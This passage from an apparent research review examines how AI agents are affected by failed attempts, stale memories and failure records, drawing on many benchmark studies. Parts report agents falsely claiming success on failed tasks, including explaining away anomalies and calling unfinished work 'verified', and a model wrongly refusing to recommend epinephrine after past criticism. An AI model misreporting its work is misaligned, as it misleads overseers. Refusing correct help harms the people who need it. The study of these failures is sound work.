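| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |

All of these are reasoning models, so a wrong attempt in the prompt can lower a model's score even when the model thinks before answering. The strongest models lost only a few points, though, and newer ones may lose even less. Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on mathematics, so the table provides little evidence of how those models behave in a long coding session.

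Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong, although the Nemotron models largely recovered then. So detecting an error and avoiding its influence seem to be partly separate abilities.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how closely the new answers resembled the drafts in the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than answers written without one. The models were reusing parts of a failed line of reasoning, a looser kind of repetition than reissuing a command. Most of the drafts came from other models, so an agent can be drawn towards a mistake it didn't make.

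Training reduced the problem but did not solve it. The researchers taught GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 18% to 41% on one set of problems but only from 19% to 21% on another. The model also became worse at using correct drafts.

### Should the agent restart with a clean context?

If leaving a failed attempt in the prompt does harm, the obvious remedy is a *plain retry*, in which the agent tries again from the original starting point with no memory of the failure.

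Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, makes the case for it with a mathematical model. An attempt has T steps, and all of them must succeed. With a clean context each step fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt, the context is contaminated and each step fails with a higher probability, ε₁. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T, and every later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

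P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang applies this model to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three (1 − 0.239³). Under the model, the 81.2% result implies that one failure cuts the agent's chance of success on the next attempt from 76.1% to 11.3%. With eight steps per attempt, the error rate per step rises about sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%. The agent would need 15 attempts to reach a 95% chance of success, compared with three if failures didn't affect later attempts.

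Yang's conclusion that clearing the context before a retry always helps follows directly from the assumption that a failed attempt raises the error rate. The Verdent figures don't test that assumption, because Yang chose p₁ to match a single number and the model was bound to fit it. Yang also takes Verdent's description of "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" to mean that the failed attempts stayed in the context.

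Differences in task difficulty would explain the same figures equally well, and they also kept repeated attempts from being independent in BOBA. If success rates across tasks followed a Beta distribution with α = 0.18 and β = 0.056, the agent would solve 76% of tasks after one attempt and 81% after three without any contamination, and clearing the context would not help. Yang's comparison data include a similar shortfall without contamination. An agent called USEagent solved 49.5% of its tasks within five fresh attempts, when 86.7% would be expected if the attempts were independent. Yang attributes this to task difficulty, which the model leaves out.

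Contextual drag is better evidence for a clean restart because Cheng and colleagues compared the same model on the same problems with and without a wrong draft. They also let GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers over several rounds, and its accuracy gradually fell. Accuracy rose steadily when the model instead wrote separate answers from a clean context and the researchers took the most common one.

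Gumaan's results seem to contradict this, since deleting the failed attempt produced more repetition than any other method. This happened because deletion restores the exact context in which the model chose the failed action, and a model that always picks its most likely next token will make the same choice again.

The objection is weaker if the model samples, meaning it picks each token at random according to its probability. Suppose a single token decides between a failing action, with a probability of 60%, and a working one, with 40%. With greedy decoding, the agent repeats the failing action every time. With ordinary sampling, the chance that five clean restarts all repeat it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

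But many systems sample at a lower *temperature*, which makes likely choices even more likely. Temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the failing action's probability becomes 88%, and the chance of five repeats in a row is 54%. If the model originally gave the failing action 99%, the chance of five repeats is 95% even at a temperature of 1. Sampling therefore answers the objection only if the model gives a working alternative a reasonable chance.

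Repeated sampling is also no substitute for removing the failed action from the prompt. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. When they sampled repeatedly in 208 ALFWorld situations where an action had just failed, the model proposed some sensible alternatives but still favoured the failed action. It did so even when they replaced the task with a different one, so the preference had little to do with the goal. Qwen, a conventional model used for comparison, did not prefer the failed action, so the finding may not extend to most current agents.

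Even with sampling, a clean restart throws away what the agent learned. If the sandbox blocks the network, the agent has to discover this again on every new attempt. Gumaan proposes a rule that avoids both problems. The context after a failure should differ from the context before it, and the difference should not be the failed action itself. A new context with a short description of the failure would meet that condition.

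Cheng and colleagues tested something similar by having the model write a fresh strategy and then keep only the useful steps of the wrong draft. On difficult science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 17% with the full draft to 44%, close to the 47% it reached with no draft. Results for other models and tasks were mixed, and it would take experiments on program repair to show whether such notes beat a plain retry there.

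Clearing the context does not undo what the failed attempt did to the outside world, such as leaving a half-finished edit in a file. A harness that restarts an agent should therefore restore the files or list what has changed, and pass on any idempotency keys.

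## Why do agents keep avoiding what would now work?

Over-avoidance can start later than repetition, when the failed command is no longer in the prompt and only a note such as "no network access here" remains. Any learner that uses past results to decide what to try next, not just a language model, tends to underrate options that gave bad results early on, even if it handles every result correctly.

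### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) called this tendency the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot stove, or on a cold one.

Agents keep avoiding a tool that would now work because they see no new results from it once they stop using it. Their low opinion of the tool therefore goes uncorrected, whereas an agent that overrates a tool keeps using it and lowers its opinion when the tool fails.

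Suppose a web service answers half of all requests, and an agent makes a second request only if the first one worked. The agent then estimates the service's success rate as the share of its requests that worked.

| First request | Second request | Probability | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not made | 1/2 | 0 |
| Works | Fails | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Works | Works | 1/4 | 1 |

The average estimate is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. Each estimate is a correct average of what the agent saw, and the service never changed. The average is too low because agents whose first request fails never correct their estimate, while a second request lowers half of the estimates that began with a success. If engineers repair the service after the first request, the error grows, because the agents that saw a failure keep an estimate of 0 for a service that now always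 works.

Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a bad impression only reduces further tries instead of ending them. In one example, payoffs vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average is −0.14 in expectation, and 59% of learners end up below zero. This happens because ten new samples shrink a first average of +1 to 1/6 on average, while one new sample shrinks a first average of −1 only to −2/3. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but an agent often has only a few attempts to go on.

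*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that under many standard bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, an option's average observed payoff tends to be lower than its true average. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) adds that stopping at a favourable moment, or reporting only the option that looked best, pushes the observed average up. An agent may therefore underrate the tools it dropped and overrate the one it settled on.

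An agent that keeps using a method that has stopped working will correct its good impression of it only if it notices the failures. If it doesn't, that impression can last as long as a wrongly bad one. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small, unannounced changes to a calendar, a task list and a mail service. In one case, they renamed the field for an event's participants from "attendees" to "guests", and the service accepted calls with the old name but stored the event without participants. When the documentation left out what a value meant, agents new to the task succeeded 63% of the time, while agents with experience from before the change succeeded only 23% of the time. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience reported that the task was done in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

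### What removes the bias, and at what cost

The simplest remedy is to make the second request even when the first fails. The average estimate is then exactly 0.5. The agent makes two requests instead of an average of 1.5, and all the extra ones go to a service that has just failed. These extra requests are a minor burden for a web search but not for a payment. Retrying only occasionally avoids most of them but removes little of the bias. If the agent retries after one failure in five, the average estimate rises only from 0.375 to 0.40.

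Another remedy is a *prior*, an initial belief about how reliable services usually are, which stops a single failure from driving the estimate to 0. If the agent starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its estimate is (successes + 1) / (requests + 2), which gives 1/3 after one failure, 1/2 after a success and a failure, and 3/4 after two successes. For the service that works half the time, the average estimate rises to 0.48. Across many services whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average estimate is exactly 0.5, which is also the true average. Denrell proves that the two averages match for any Bayesian learner with an accurate prior. Even then, half of the estimates are below 0.5 and only a third are above it.

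However, the prior has to be roughly right. If most services that fail once are broken, this prior makes the agent too hopeful. A better estimate also may not make the agent try again. An agent that only uses services it rates above 50% will still avoid one it rates at 1/3.

Agents can also allow for the missing results by pooling their records. Suppose 100 agents follow the original rule and report to a shared memory. On average, 50 of them stop after one failed request and the other 50 make two requests each, so the memory receives 150 results, including 75 successes. The pooled success rate is 50%, which is correct. Averaging the agents' 100 separate estimates would give 37.5%, because an agent with one result would count as much as an agent with two. A shared memory should therefore store counts of attempts and successes instead of each agent's conclusion. This takes little effort, but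 it only helps if many agents try the same thing under similar conditions.

Denrell and March point out that slower, less exact learning and unreliable recall also weaken the effect, but make the learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor. The same trade-off applies to agent memory. If a harness drops some failure records, the agent will avoid fewer approaches that would now work, but it will repeat more that still fail.

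### From one failure to a general rule

In these examples, a failure lowers the agent's opinion only of the option that failed. A language model can also write a rule against options it has never tried. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on text games with unfamiliar rules, including one in which players combine ingredients to make gems. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, revised its own prompt between rounds. After a single combination failed, it added a rule against many others, one of which would have worked. In another run, Opus 5 decided after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible to make and kept making the ones it knew.

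These are individual runs from the logs, so they don't show how common the error is. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports a similar habit in a gambling task, where GPT agents tended to turn early outcomes into clear rules and then follow them. Li and colleagues suggest recording where each rule came from, so that the agent can go back to the evidence and revise the rule.

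### A withdrawn ban that agents rarely checked

Sometimes another person or agent has already collected the results that would correct a bad impression. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents would look up such results when doing so was easy.

The model plays the growth agent for a software company and inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions. One of them records that discounts brought in 31% more new accounts but renewals fell by 12 points, and it ends with a ban on further discounts. On day 76, with a competitor undercutting the company, the agent can look up the original records behind two of the six memories. If a newer record has replaced the original, the archive returns both. On day 79, the competitor cuts its prices again, and the agent has to choose one of five responses, one of which is a discount.

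In half of the episodes, the ban is out of date. The company re-analysed the data on day 68, found that the fall in renewals was an attribution error, and approved discounts as a response to price competition. The six memories contain no sign of this, so the agent can learn of it only by using one of its two checks on the ban.

The first runs used three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. The agents checked the memory containing the ban in 20% of episodes, and in 23% when Nakayashiki repeated the experiment with new wording. An agent picking two memories at random would have checked it 33% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the ban with neutral text, the agents checked the same memory in 67% and 73% of episodes.

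As a result, they usually obeyed a ban that no longer applied: in 77% of the relevant episodes in the first run, 75% in the repeat, and 75% in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. In the first two runs, the agents looked up the outdated ban in 69 episodes, saw the correction, and followed it every time. In the other 231 episodes, they went against the ban only three times.

In one episode, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to improve the messages that new users see. It asked to check two memories that supported similar measures, but it cited the ban as a reason against discounts without asking to check it. Nakayashiki had earlier found the same general pattern, in which agents mostly check the memories that support the plan they already have.

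The study's main intervention was to replace one of Haiku's two choices with the record behind the ban. When the archive did this in that episode, the agent switched to a small trial of discounts.

| Experiment, with an outdated ban | Correct decisions with the agent's own checks | Correct decisions with one check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 23% | 97% |
| Repeat with new wording | 25% | 98% |
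| Supplier scenario | 25% | 87% |
| Supplier scenario, corrected | 24% | 97% |
| Repeat with conditions in random order | 16% | 97% |
| Ten other models | 37% | 99% |

The original supplier scenario mistakenly gave agents a good reason not to switch suppliers even after they had seen the correction, because the current contract expired in three days and switching took six weeks.

Models differed widely in how often they checked. In the first run, Opus 5 never checked the outdated ban, while Sonnet 5 checked it in 76% of episodes. Haiku 4.5 never checked it in the first run but always did in the corrected supplier scenario, so checking doesn't depend only on the model.

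Developers can't deploy the redirected check, because it depends on the experimenter's knowledge of which memory matters. Nakayashiki therefore tried instructions that don't identify that memory, using a version of the scenario in which three of the six memories contained restrictions. A one-sentence instruction to prefer memories "that state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions" raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. An instruction to prefer the oldest memories had no effect. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory made no clear difference, perhaps because a date shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters.

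The one-sentence rule may work less well elsewhere. The outdated ban also blocked the most tempting action, so a rule that favoured relevant bans was likely to lead agents to it. Agents also had two checks for three restrictions, so one that followed the rule but otherwise chose at random would have found the outdated ban two times in three. With only one check, agents given the rule found the outdated ban in 44% of episodes, compared with 33% by chance.

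The setting is also artificial. Nakayashiki wrote both the memories and the correction, and a single lookup always revealed the correction. The experiments can't show how often stored bans go out of date in real use. The neglect also depended on how few checks the agents had. In one experiment, agents with two checks looked up the ban in 17% of episodes, while agents with four did so in 89%.

### Avoidance after harsh criticism

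The discount ban rested on a measured loss, but a model may also avoid an answer because a user once attacked it for giving that answer. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes 150 such conversations under the label "Trauma", used only as an analogy for the behaviour.

In one example, a model recommends epinephrine, the standard emergency drug, for a child with a severe allergic reaction. The user insults the model and reveals that this child has a rare disorder that makes the drug fatal. Later the user asks about a different, otherwise healthy child who is in allergic shock after a bee sting. The model has learned to avoid recommending epinephrine, so it refuses to do so even though the drug is now the right treatment.

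GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. The table gives the average scores out of 100. The last four rows show systems that store parts of a conversation and retrieve them later.

| Memory | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Full conversation | 69.4 | 90.3 |
| LightMem | 72.5 | 73.6 |
| MemOS | 79.0 | 79.5 |
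| SimpleMem | 66.5 | 78.5 |
| EverMemOS | 86.1 | 86.1 |

Memory lowered the score in nine of the ten comparisons, though only slightly with EverMemOS. EverMemOS's two scores match to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Qwen did slightly better with the full conversation than without it, so a harsh history does not always cause avoidance.

Wang and colleagues also tested Gemini on histories that kept the medical facts but left out the abuse. Its score rose from 69.4 to 84.3, and its correctness from 66% to 91%, close to the 92% it reached without memory. So the model could usually tell that the warning applied only to the first patient. But the instructions for writing the hostile conversations also called for an explicit order never to give the answer again and a promise by the assistant to obey. In some of its refusals, Gemini may have been obeying that order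 rather than applying a lesson from a bad outcome.

Wang and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that said, among other things, that earlier criticism should not stop the models from using a method that is now correct. When the models were given the full conversation, the warning raised the overall score across all the benchmark's categories by 11.8 points for Gemini and 4.2 for Qwen.

### When avoidance is right

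Agents are often right to avoid an action that failed before. Repeating a failed search takes only seconds, but an agent that once deleted a customer's database shouldn't repeat that action to test whether the backups now work.

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how unequal the consequences of outdated records can be. Agents had to cross an 8×8 grid of ice and deadly holes, using a memory that labelled every square safe or dangerous. The researchers then changed some of the squares and showed the agents the current grid. When the changes came in clusters, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, died in 74% of attempts with the outdated memory and 28% with no memory. The much stronger Qwen3.6-Plus died in 12% and 8%. A square wrongly marked safe can kill the agent, whereas one wrongly marked dangerous can only force a detour or, at worst, keep the agent from reaching the goal.

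Given images of the new grid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 94.5% of the safe squares that had become deadly but only 63.6% of the deadly squares that had become safe. Missing a newly safe square is better than missing a newly deadly one. But Qwen detected nearly all of both, so a model can detect new dangers without overlooking that old ones are gone.

Nakayashiki's results support avoidance too. When the ban on discounts was still valid, agents with the ban in memory made the right decision in 149 of 150 episodes, mostly without checking it. When the same memory lacked the ban, they chose the harmful discount in 32 of 150. Together with the results for outdated bans, these figures give a rough break-even point. If a harmful discount and a missed opportunity are equally harmful, keeping such bans in memory helps only if at least 75% of them are still valid. If the harmful discount is ten times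 as harmful, 23% is enough.

Some tests treat avoidance as the correct answer. In an example from the grading instructions of *ImplicitMemBench* (2026), a certain keyword consistently leads to a timeout, and the agent passes if it learns to avoid the keyword or asks for clarification. This is sensible while the keyword still leads to timeouts, but an agent trained only on such tests would get no credit for discovering that the service had recovered.

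A ban may also guard against a harm too rare to show up in a few trials. Ten safe attempts in a row are compatible with an accident rate of about one in four. Some bans are instructions rather than predictions of failure. If a manager has told an agent never to deploy software on a Friday, one successful Friday deployment doesn't entitle the agent to drop the rule.

These are good reasons not to repeat a dangerous action, but an agent can often investigate a ban without breaking it. Nakayashiki's agents only had to read a record. When the ban was still valid, redirecting a check to it did no harm, and the agents made the right decision in all 150 episodes of the first run. Other agents could read the original error message, ask the person who set the rule, or try the action in a copy of the system where it can do no damage. An expiry date on the ban could prompt such a check, and whether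 the check is worth making depends on the resources it takes and what is at stake. These checks are much easier if the harness has stored the ban's provenance.

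## Which kind of record helps the next attempt?

After a failed attempt, a harness can pass the full transcript to the next attempt. It can instead ask the agent for a *lesson*, a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently, or run a program over the transcript to pick out *extracted signals* such as failing tests and error messages. It can also pass on nothing, which makes the next attempt a plain retry.

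The transcript contains the most information, because the shorter records all come from it. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, measure a similar loss in bits for programs that run but return a wrong answer. Let L be the unknown location of the fault, τ the trace of every variable's value during a test, y the value the program returns, and b the verdict, pass or fail. The trace determines the returned value, which determines the verdict. Each step can lose information about the fault but cannot add any:

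I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

Here I(L; b) is the average number of bits by which knowing b reduces the uncertainty about L. A verdict gives at most one bit and often far less. If 1,000 possible edits are equally likely to be the right one, an agent needs about 10 bits to identify it. One failed edit provides only log₂ 1000 − log₂ 999, or about 0.0014 bits.

A lesson written from a transcript can't add evidence that the transcript lacked, but it may still be more useful than the transcript. A model can overlook the one relevant line in a long log, and a failed call left in the prompt can lead a small model to copy it. The value of a lesson therefore depends on how well the agent picks out what mattered.

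### Can an agent explain its own failure?

In Reflexion, an influential method from 2023, the model writes a reflection after each failed attempt, and the harness adds it to the prompt for the next attempt on the assumption that it can help. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old Reflexion logs in which GPT-3.5 had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent wrote at least one reflection on 50 of the tasks. On 16 of those, which the paper calls *frozen* environments, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones.

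None of the 121 reflections from the frozen environments named the task's object. In one case the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the harness restated the task before every attempt.

Zero out of 121 is extreme enough to need checking. Dixit and colleagues report that the agent took 7.6 attempts on average to solve these tasks, but it is hard to see how an agent that kept looking for a tomato ended up delivering a mug. A mix-up between the logs and the task files would also produce a zero. Dixit and colleagues also count none of the tasks as solved within ten attempts, which conflicts with the attempt numbers they list.

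Their rerun without memory suggests that bad reflections explain only some of the failures. With its memory wiped before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks immediately, where the original runs had needed seven and eight attempts. It failed each of the other 14 tasks ten times in a row.

Dixit and colleagues then replaced the agent's self-diagnosis with signals extracted by a program, which listed every action that had returned "Nothing happens" and every action the agent had repeated. The harness added this list and the task description to the reflection prompt. With this prompt, 86% of reflections named the right object, and the average share of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. GPT-4o-mini, a slightly newer model, named the right object in every reflection without extraction, and solved two.

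Current models rarely forget the task, but they still misjudge why they failed. In Bolt Unscrew, one of the games in *LongPuzzleBench*, the player frees planks by moving screws into empty holes. Once all the holes are full, the level is lost, but the game gives no sign of this. The researchers placed GPT-5.6-Sol in 24 such positions. In two thirds of the runs, the model attributed the rejected moves to missed clicks and tried other holes, and only 8 of the 24 runs recovered. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the position required recovery, 23 runs recovered.

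The agent's notes contained the same mistake. GPT-5.6-Sol summarized each of 24 failures for the next attempt. It attributed all 24 to execution or missing observations, never mentioned that the holes had run out, and in 15 summaries advised resuming the failed plan. However, none of the 126 retries completed its level, whether the agent had a summary, the full history or no memory, so the experiment can't show which record was best.

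Xie and colleagues' robot benchmark separates diagnosis from skill more clearly. Each task contains a trap, a hidden feature of the scene that makes the obvious strategy fail every time. Repeating the same action would help after a slip, but it doesn't help here. In one task, a transparent lid covers the box where two blue cubes have to go, and none of the four models removed it in 36 attempts. In another, a card with one weighted end tips off a shelf if the robot slides it out heavy end first. After failing this way, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 chose the same end again in 10 of 11 retries. On tasks like this, they usually adjusted the speed or changed position slightly instead.

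Xie and colleagues took failed attempts from each model and started a fresh agent with the record of each attempt. They then added more and more information about the failure. The table shows how often a single retry succeeded.

| What the researchers told the agent | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also the measured error, such as a distance from the target | 53% | 50% | 25% |
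| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Opus 5.5 could nearly always carry out the repair once it knew the cause, so it had been missing the diagnosis. Sonnet 5.5 still failed 39% of the time, partly because it handled objects less reliably. Each model had only 14 to 18 failed attempts, retried twice, so the drop for Opus in the last row (from 28 successes to 25) could be chance. Xie and colleagues think agents followed the prescribed repair too mechanically when something small went wrong.

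An agent that believes it has succeeded won't write a failure record. On the covered box and one other task where the failure was hard to see, agents claimed success after 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the agent had noticed something odd and explained it away. Opus, for example, found that the gripper kept stopping early on its way into the covered box. It assumed the cube had reached the bottom, released it on the lid and reported the cubes as "all resting flat and verified".

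Telling Opus to verify every goal condition raised its success rate from 0% to only 13%, compared with 88% when the researchers told it the cause of the failure. An agent won't look for a lid if it doesn't suspect there is one. The verdict in a failure record should therefore come from an outside check, such as a test suite, whenever one exists.

### Does a record beat a plain retry?

An agent that fails once often succeeds on the second try with no memory of the first, so an improvement after a failure doesn't show that the record helped. Ye, Zhou and colleagues included plain retries for this reason in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026). GPT-5.4-mini made six attempts at each of 75 real bugs in Python projects, with at most eight responses per attempt, and failed 181 times. After each failure, Ye and colleagues reset the files and retried the bug under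 five conditions.

In one condition the agent received a shortened transcript. In another it received a lesson that the same model had written from that transcript, so comparing the two isolates the effect of summarising. The extracted signals were the failing tests, up to 30 error lines and the names of the files the agent had changed.

| What the retry received | Fixed the bug | Gain over a plain retry, in points (95% interval) | Fixed it without failing other tests |
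|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | – | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 9.4 (−0.5 to 18.9) | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 7.2 (−2.3 to 17.4) | 35.6% |
| Extracted signals | 35.4% | 5.5 (−1.2 to 12.8) | 30.4% |
| Lesson and signals | 39.8% | 9.9 (1.5 to 19.1) | 30.9% |

Every kind of record did better than no record, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lesson did 1.7 points worse than the transcript, with an interval from 8.7 points worse to 4.9 better. It was also more expensive because it required an extra model call. A plain retry cost about 2.1 cents, and the transcript added 0.4 cents while the lesson added 0.9. Summarising showed no benefit with the larger GPT-5.4 either.

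On the first 46 bugs alone, the transcript beat a plain retry by a statistically significant 18.6 points, but on the remaining 29 it was 5.9 points behind. Ye and colleagues estimate that a reliable test of a 7-point gain would need two to six times as many bugs.

The last column of the table comes from running each project's full test suite on the successful fixes. When the agent had the transcript, 11 of 71 fixes failed a test that the reference fix passes, compared with 3 of 67 when it had the lesson and 3 of 54 after a plain retry. An agent that has seen exactly how its last patch failed may tailor the next one too narrowly to the tests that failed. But these counts are small, and many of the failed tests in one project only checked code formatting.

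The record mainly affected whether the agent attempted a fix. Without memory, 31% of retries ended with no change to any Python file, because the agent declared the task done or ran out of responses or output. With the transcript, 14% did. Among retries that edited a file the reference fix changes, 44% succeeded without memory and 46% with the transcript.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the agent only needed to know that it had failed. In new runs, they told it in a notice that the previous attempt had not passed and that the files were back in their original state. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 28% of the bugs with no information about the earlier attempt, 31% with the notice, 37% with the lesson and 43% with the transcript. GPT-5.4 fixed 48%, 41%, 47% and 58%, in the same order. The only significant difference was that GPT-5.4-mini did 12 points better with the transcript than with the notice,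 which suggests that the details in the transcript also matter.

The robot tasks give much clearer evidence that memory helps. Opus 5.5 failed its first attempt on 57 scenes, and Xie and colleagues let it retry each one up to twice with different parts of its history.

| What the agent kept from earlier attempts | Scenes recovered, of 57 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 |
| Camera images and verdicts | 22 |
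| Images, verdicts and the robot's status reports | 29 |
| Everything, including its own commands and reasoning | 36 |

Opus recovered only with the full history in 23 scenes and only without it in one, a net gain of 22. Observations alone, with all of the agent's commands and explanations removed, accounted for 15 of those 22 extra recoveries, so most of the benefit was available without any diagnosis in the record.

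On programming problems, a detailed record helps with some mistakes and not others. Adnan and Kuhn gave Qwen2.5 models six more tries at tasks the models had failed to solve in their first six. In one condition, the model started afresh each time. In the other, whenever its program failed a visible test, the model saw that program with the value of each variable written beside the code.

On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the annotated program led to solutions for 299 of 1,014 tasks, compared with 227 for fresh attempts. On the competition problems of LiveCodeBench, it led to solutions for 22 of 449, compared with 29 for fresh attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn attribute the different results to what a trace exposes. It exposes a mistake in carrying out a sound plan, such as a wrong condition, but if the model has chosen the wrong algorithm,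 the trace only records the steps of that algorithm.

On BigCodeBench, the annotations also cut the share of repairs that resubmitted identical code from 28% to 8%. But more detail was not always better. Showing the values for every failing test led to 261 solved tasks, 38 fewer than showing them for just one test.

A lesson can also be stored in the model's weights. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Qwen3.6-27B reflect on each failure, then training a small add-on to its weights from the reflection. This raised success on the GAIA assistant tasks from 38.8% to 55.8%, but allowing the model up to three attempts without any memory would have gained 10.9 of those 17 points. The agent performed worse with an add-on made for the wrong task than with none, and neither the agent nor a developer can read an add-on to find what is wrong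 with it.

### When the record describes an earlier version of the work

An accurate trace can still mislead an agent if the program has changed since the trace was recorded. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured this on 27 short Python exercises, each with one wrong program and one correct one. They gave a model the correct program with test feedback and asked for a revision, allowing it to return the program unchanged. In one condition, the feedback was outdated: a failure trace from the wrong program, presented as if it described the correct one. They ran each exercise five times per condition, so each condition tested 135 revisions of a correct program.

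| Feedback given with the correct program | Spoiled by the 14B model | Spoiled by the 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Current trace | 4 | 5 |
| Outdated failure trace | 34 | 12 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 17 | 2 |
| Notice that no feedback was available | 10 | 0 |

Both are Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 7 billion parameters. In one exercise, the wrong program shifted each letter by 12 places instead of 4. The outdated trace led the 7B model to change the correct 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the trace were true, but they no longer described what the program did.

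The 14B model broke 22 percentage points more programs with the outdated trace than with the current one, a significant difference. Some of the damage came from just being asked for a revision, since the model also broke 17 programs after reading neutral text. The effect was smaller and not significant for the 7B model, whose five failures with the current trace were replies that contained no code.

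Gao and colleagues propose storing a fingerprint of the exact code with every test result, so that the harness can discard the result or rerun the test when the code no longer matches. Replaying the recorded runs with this rule blocked all 34 cases, but that follows almost by definition. They found no significant benefit when they tested such rules in full coding agents on 24 repository bugs. The check is still worth having because a computer can compare fingerprints almost instantly. It works for files the harness controls, but an agent can't fingerprint a remote server.

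### How rewriting damages lessons

Many memory systems ask a model to merge each new experience into its existing notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this under favourable conditions, using ARC-AGI-style puzzles, which ask for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solutions to use for its notes. After the model had updated its notes puzzle by puzzle for ten rounds, its accuracy on the same 19 had fallen from 100% to 53%. When it wrote the notes from all the puzzles together, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

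The starting figure of 100% exaggerates the drop, because the researchers had selected puzzles the model got right. In a larger repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten, even though the notes were based on correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the process caused the damage by restricting what the model could do when it updated its notes.

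| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes freely | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, and sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw examples and writes no notes | 76.6% |

Deleting whole notes helped, but editing them did harm, partly because merging tends to remove the conditions under which a note applies. Zhang and colleagues' notes came mostly from successful examples, so their results don't show how quickly failure notes decay. But failure notes are probably at least as fragile, because they depend heavily on the conditions that merging tends to remove.

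Stronger models also have this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four coding agents full control over their memory files, and all four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory. With memory, it reached 80% but had fallen to 68% after 400 steps.

Rewriting can also correct a mistaken lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent that used up its action budget looking for an apple and a potato. After finding the same kinds of object in later searches, the agent revised its notes to attribute the early failures to the number of actions searching takes. This is a single, paraphrased example, but an agent whose notes never changed could not have made that correction. Adding the new result beside the old one would allow the same correction without erasing the original evidence.

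### Linking a lesson to its evidence

An agent can use a short lesson and still check it against the run it came from. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built a memory in which each lesson links to a summary of its original run and to that run's full log. The system never edits a lesson. They prompt the agent to follow the links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. Unlike the retry studies, this one tested whether lessons from past tasks help with similar new tasks.

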